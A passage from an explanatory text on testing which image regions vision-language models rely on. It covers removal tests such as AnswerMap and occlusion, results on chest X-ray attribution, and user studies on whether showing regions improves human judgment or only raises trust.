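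It is also unclear how well such scores predict what a model will do on different kinds of data. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, measured whether models that answer questions about images were accurate when shown only the important objects, unsure when shown only the unimportant ones, and unaffected when unimportant ones were added. These scores predicted accuracy on a test set with a different mix of answers no better than accuracy on familiar data did. Someone who wants to use the bird classifier in a new forest should therefore test it with backgrounds from that forest.

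### Removal tests on unrestricted models

Vision-language models with the full image don't record which region they used, so researchers estimate one and then test it by removal. *AnswerMap* (2026), a method from September, estimates it by asking the model about narrow strips of the image:

1. A program cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands.
2. The model receives each band alone and answers whether it contains what the question is about.
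3. For each of the 64 cells where two bands cross, the program multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the cell scores 0.72.
4. To test the map, the program paints the eight highest cells grey and asks the original question again.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that this changed. Occlusion is an older method that covers one cell at a time and measures the effect on the answer.

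| How the deleted cells were chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| At random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Deleting the cells with the most attention changed far fewer answers, so attention is a poor guide to which cells this model's answer depends on. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small, and was less than one percentage point on two larger models, but AnswerMap needs only 16 runs per image, compared with 65 for occlusion. Blurring the cells instead of painting them grey gave almost the same result on TextVQA (54.0%), which suggests that the grey squares did not cause most of the changes.

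Nearly half of the answers on TextVQA and more than three quarters on GQA did not change after the deletion. Some of those images probably contained the evidence twice, as with the two road signs. In others, the model may have guessed from the question, or the map may not have covered all the evidence. The removal test can't distinguish these cases. With a two-part model, the mask at least shows which pixels the predictor received.

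#### When the model needs a region that doesn't support its answer

An answer can depend on a region and still be wrong. In another *AnswerMap* experiment, the model sometimes said that an object was present when it was not. Deleting the highest-scoring region changed 69.5% of these false answers, compared with 41.0% of the true ones. The false answers evidently depended on something in the image, perhaps a similar-looking object.

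Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested whether a model's dependence on an image region shows that the image contains enough evidence to answer the question. They used InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, and a set of questions, half of which had no valid answer. Masking the relevant object lowered the model's confidence by 0.143 on average, while masking a random area of the same size lowered it by 0.026. But the size of the drop distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance.

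#### Chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used removal to find cases where the right region is known. They started with 6,170 questions such as whether an X-ray shows evidence of a certain disease, each with boxes that experts had drawn around the finding. For each of six models, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

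- The model answered it correctly.
- The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from inside the boxes.
- The answer stayed the same after two different edits outside the boxes.

The models were tested once with direct answers and once with written reasoning. Only 3,940 combinations of question, model and answering style passed all three checks, about 5% of the total. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, was right less often (57.9%), but 19.9% passed.

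Most correct answers therefore had no demonstrated link to the marked finding, but this doesn't show that the model reached all of them for the wrong reasons. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to say "yes" would often be right and would still say "yes" after the edit. Other cases may have failed the test because the editor left traces of the disease or the evidence extended beyond the boxes. For example, an enlarged heart is easiest to judge against the width of the chest.

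Xiong and colleagues then tested whether 11 existing methods could find the boxes in the cases that passed. On the dataset where the methods did best, the highest average overlap was 39.2%, from a method that highlighted nearly the whole picture. Their own method, MedFocus, reached 54.3%. It blanks out one part of the anatomy at a time, such as the left lung, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Blanking worked better than realistic editing (37.9% against 32.3% on average over three datasets).

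Editing the image outside the boxes is a close precedent for the free-selector test. If the edit changes an unrestricted model's answer, it shows only that the background mattered. With a two-part model, the run with the saved mask also shows whether the background affected the answer by changing which region was selected.

### Better judgment or more trust

A region that passes these tests may still not help the person who looks at it. Seeing the region could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it could only make them more willing to accept any answer. A study can separate the two effects by comparing people who see the region with people who see only the answer. The table gives invented percentages for a test in which half the answers are wrong.

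| What people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Answer and region, more trust | 85 | 65 | 60 |
| Answer and region, better judgment | 85 | 35 | 75 |

*HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 50 participants in each study. BagNet adds up evidence from many small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with examples learned in training. Participants generally believed that a prediction was correct when given an explanation for it, which suggests that explanations increase trust. None of the four passes a selected region alone to a separate predictor, so the result may not apply to models that do.

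The design of the questions matters too. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking participants for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot from person to person. It also criticizes *HIVE* for showing the learned examples sorted by class and without their scores, although many models of this type don't use the examples that way. For a two-part model, the equivalent mistake would be to show participants the region enlarged or with context that the predictor never received.

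The CoExVQA study tested a restricted model, and people reliably told right answers from wrong ones. But that model reads text from documents, where a person can often see at once whether the box contains the answer. Birds would be a harder test, especially if the wrong answers included land birds whose selected patches look like a gull. The test could also show some participants the region that the selector chose after a change of background. If the belly convinces them of "waterbird" and the head of the same bird convinces them of "land bird", the regions are making them agree with the model without helping them find its mistakes.
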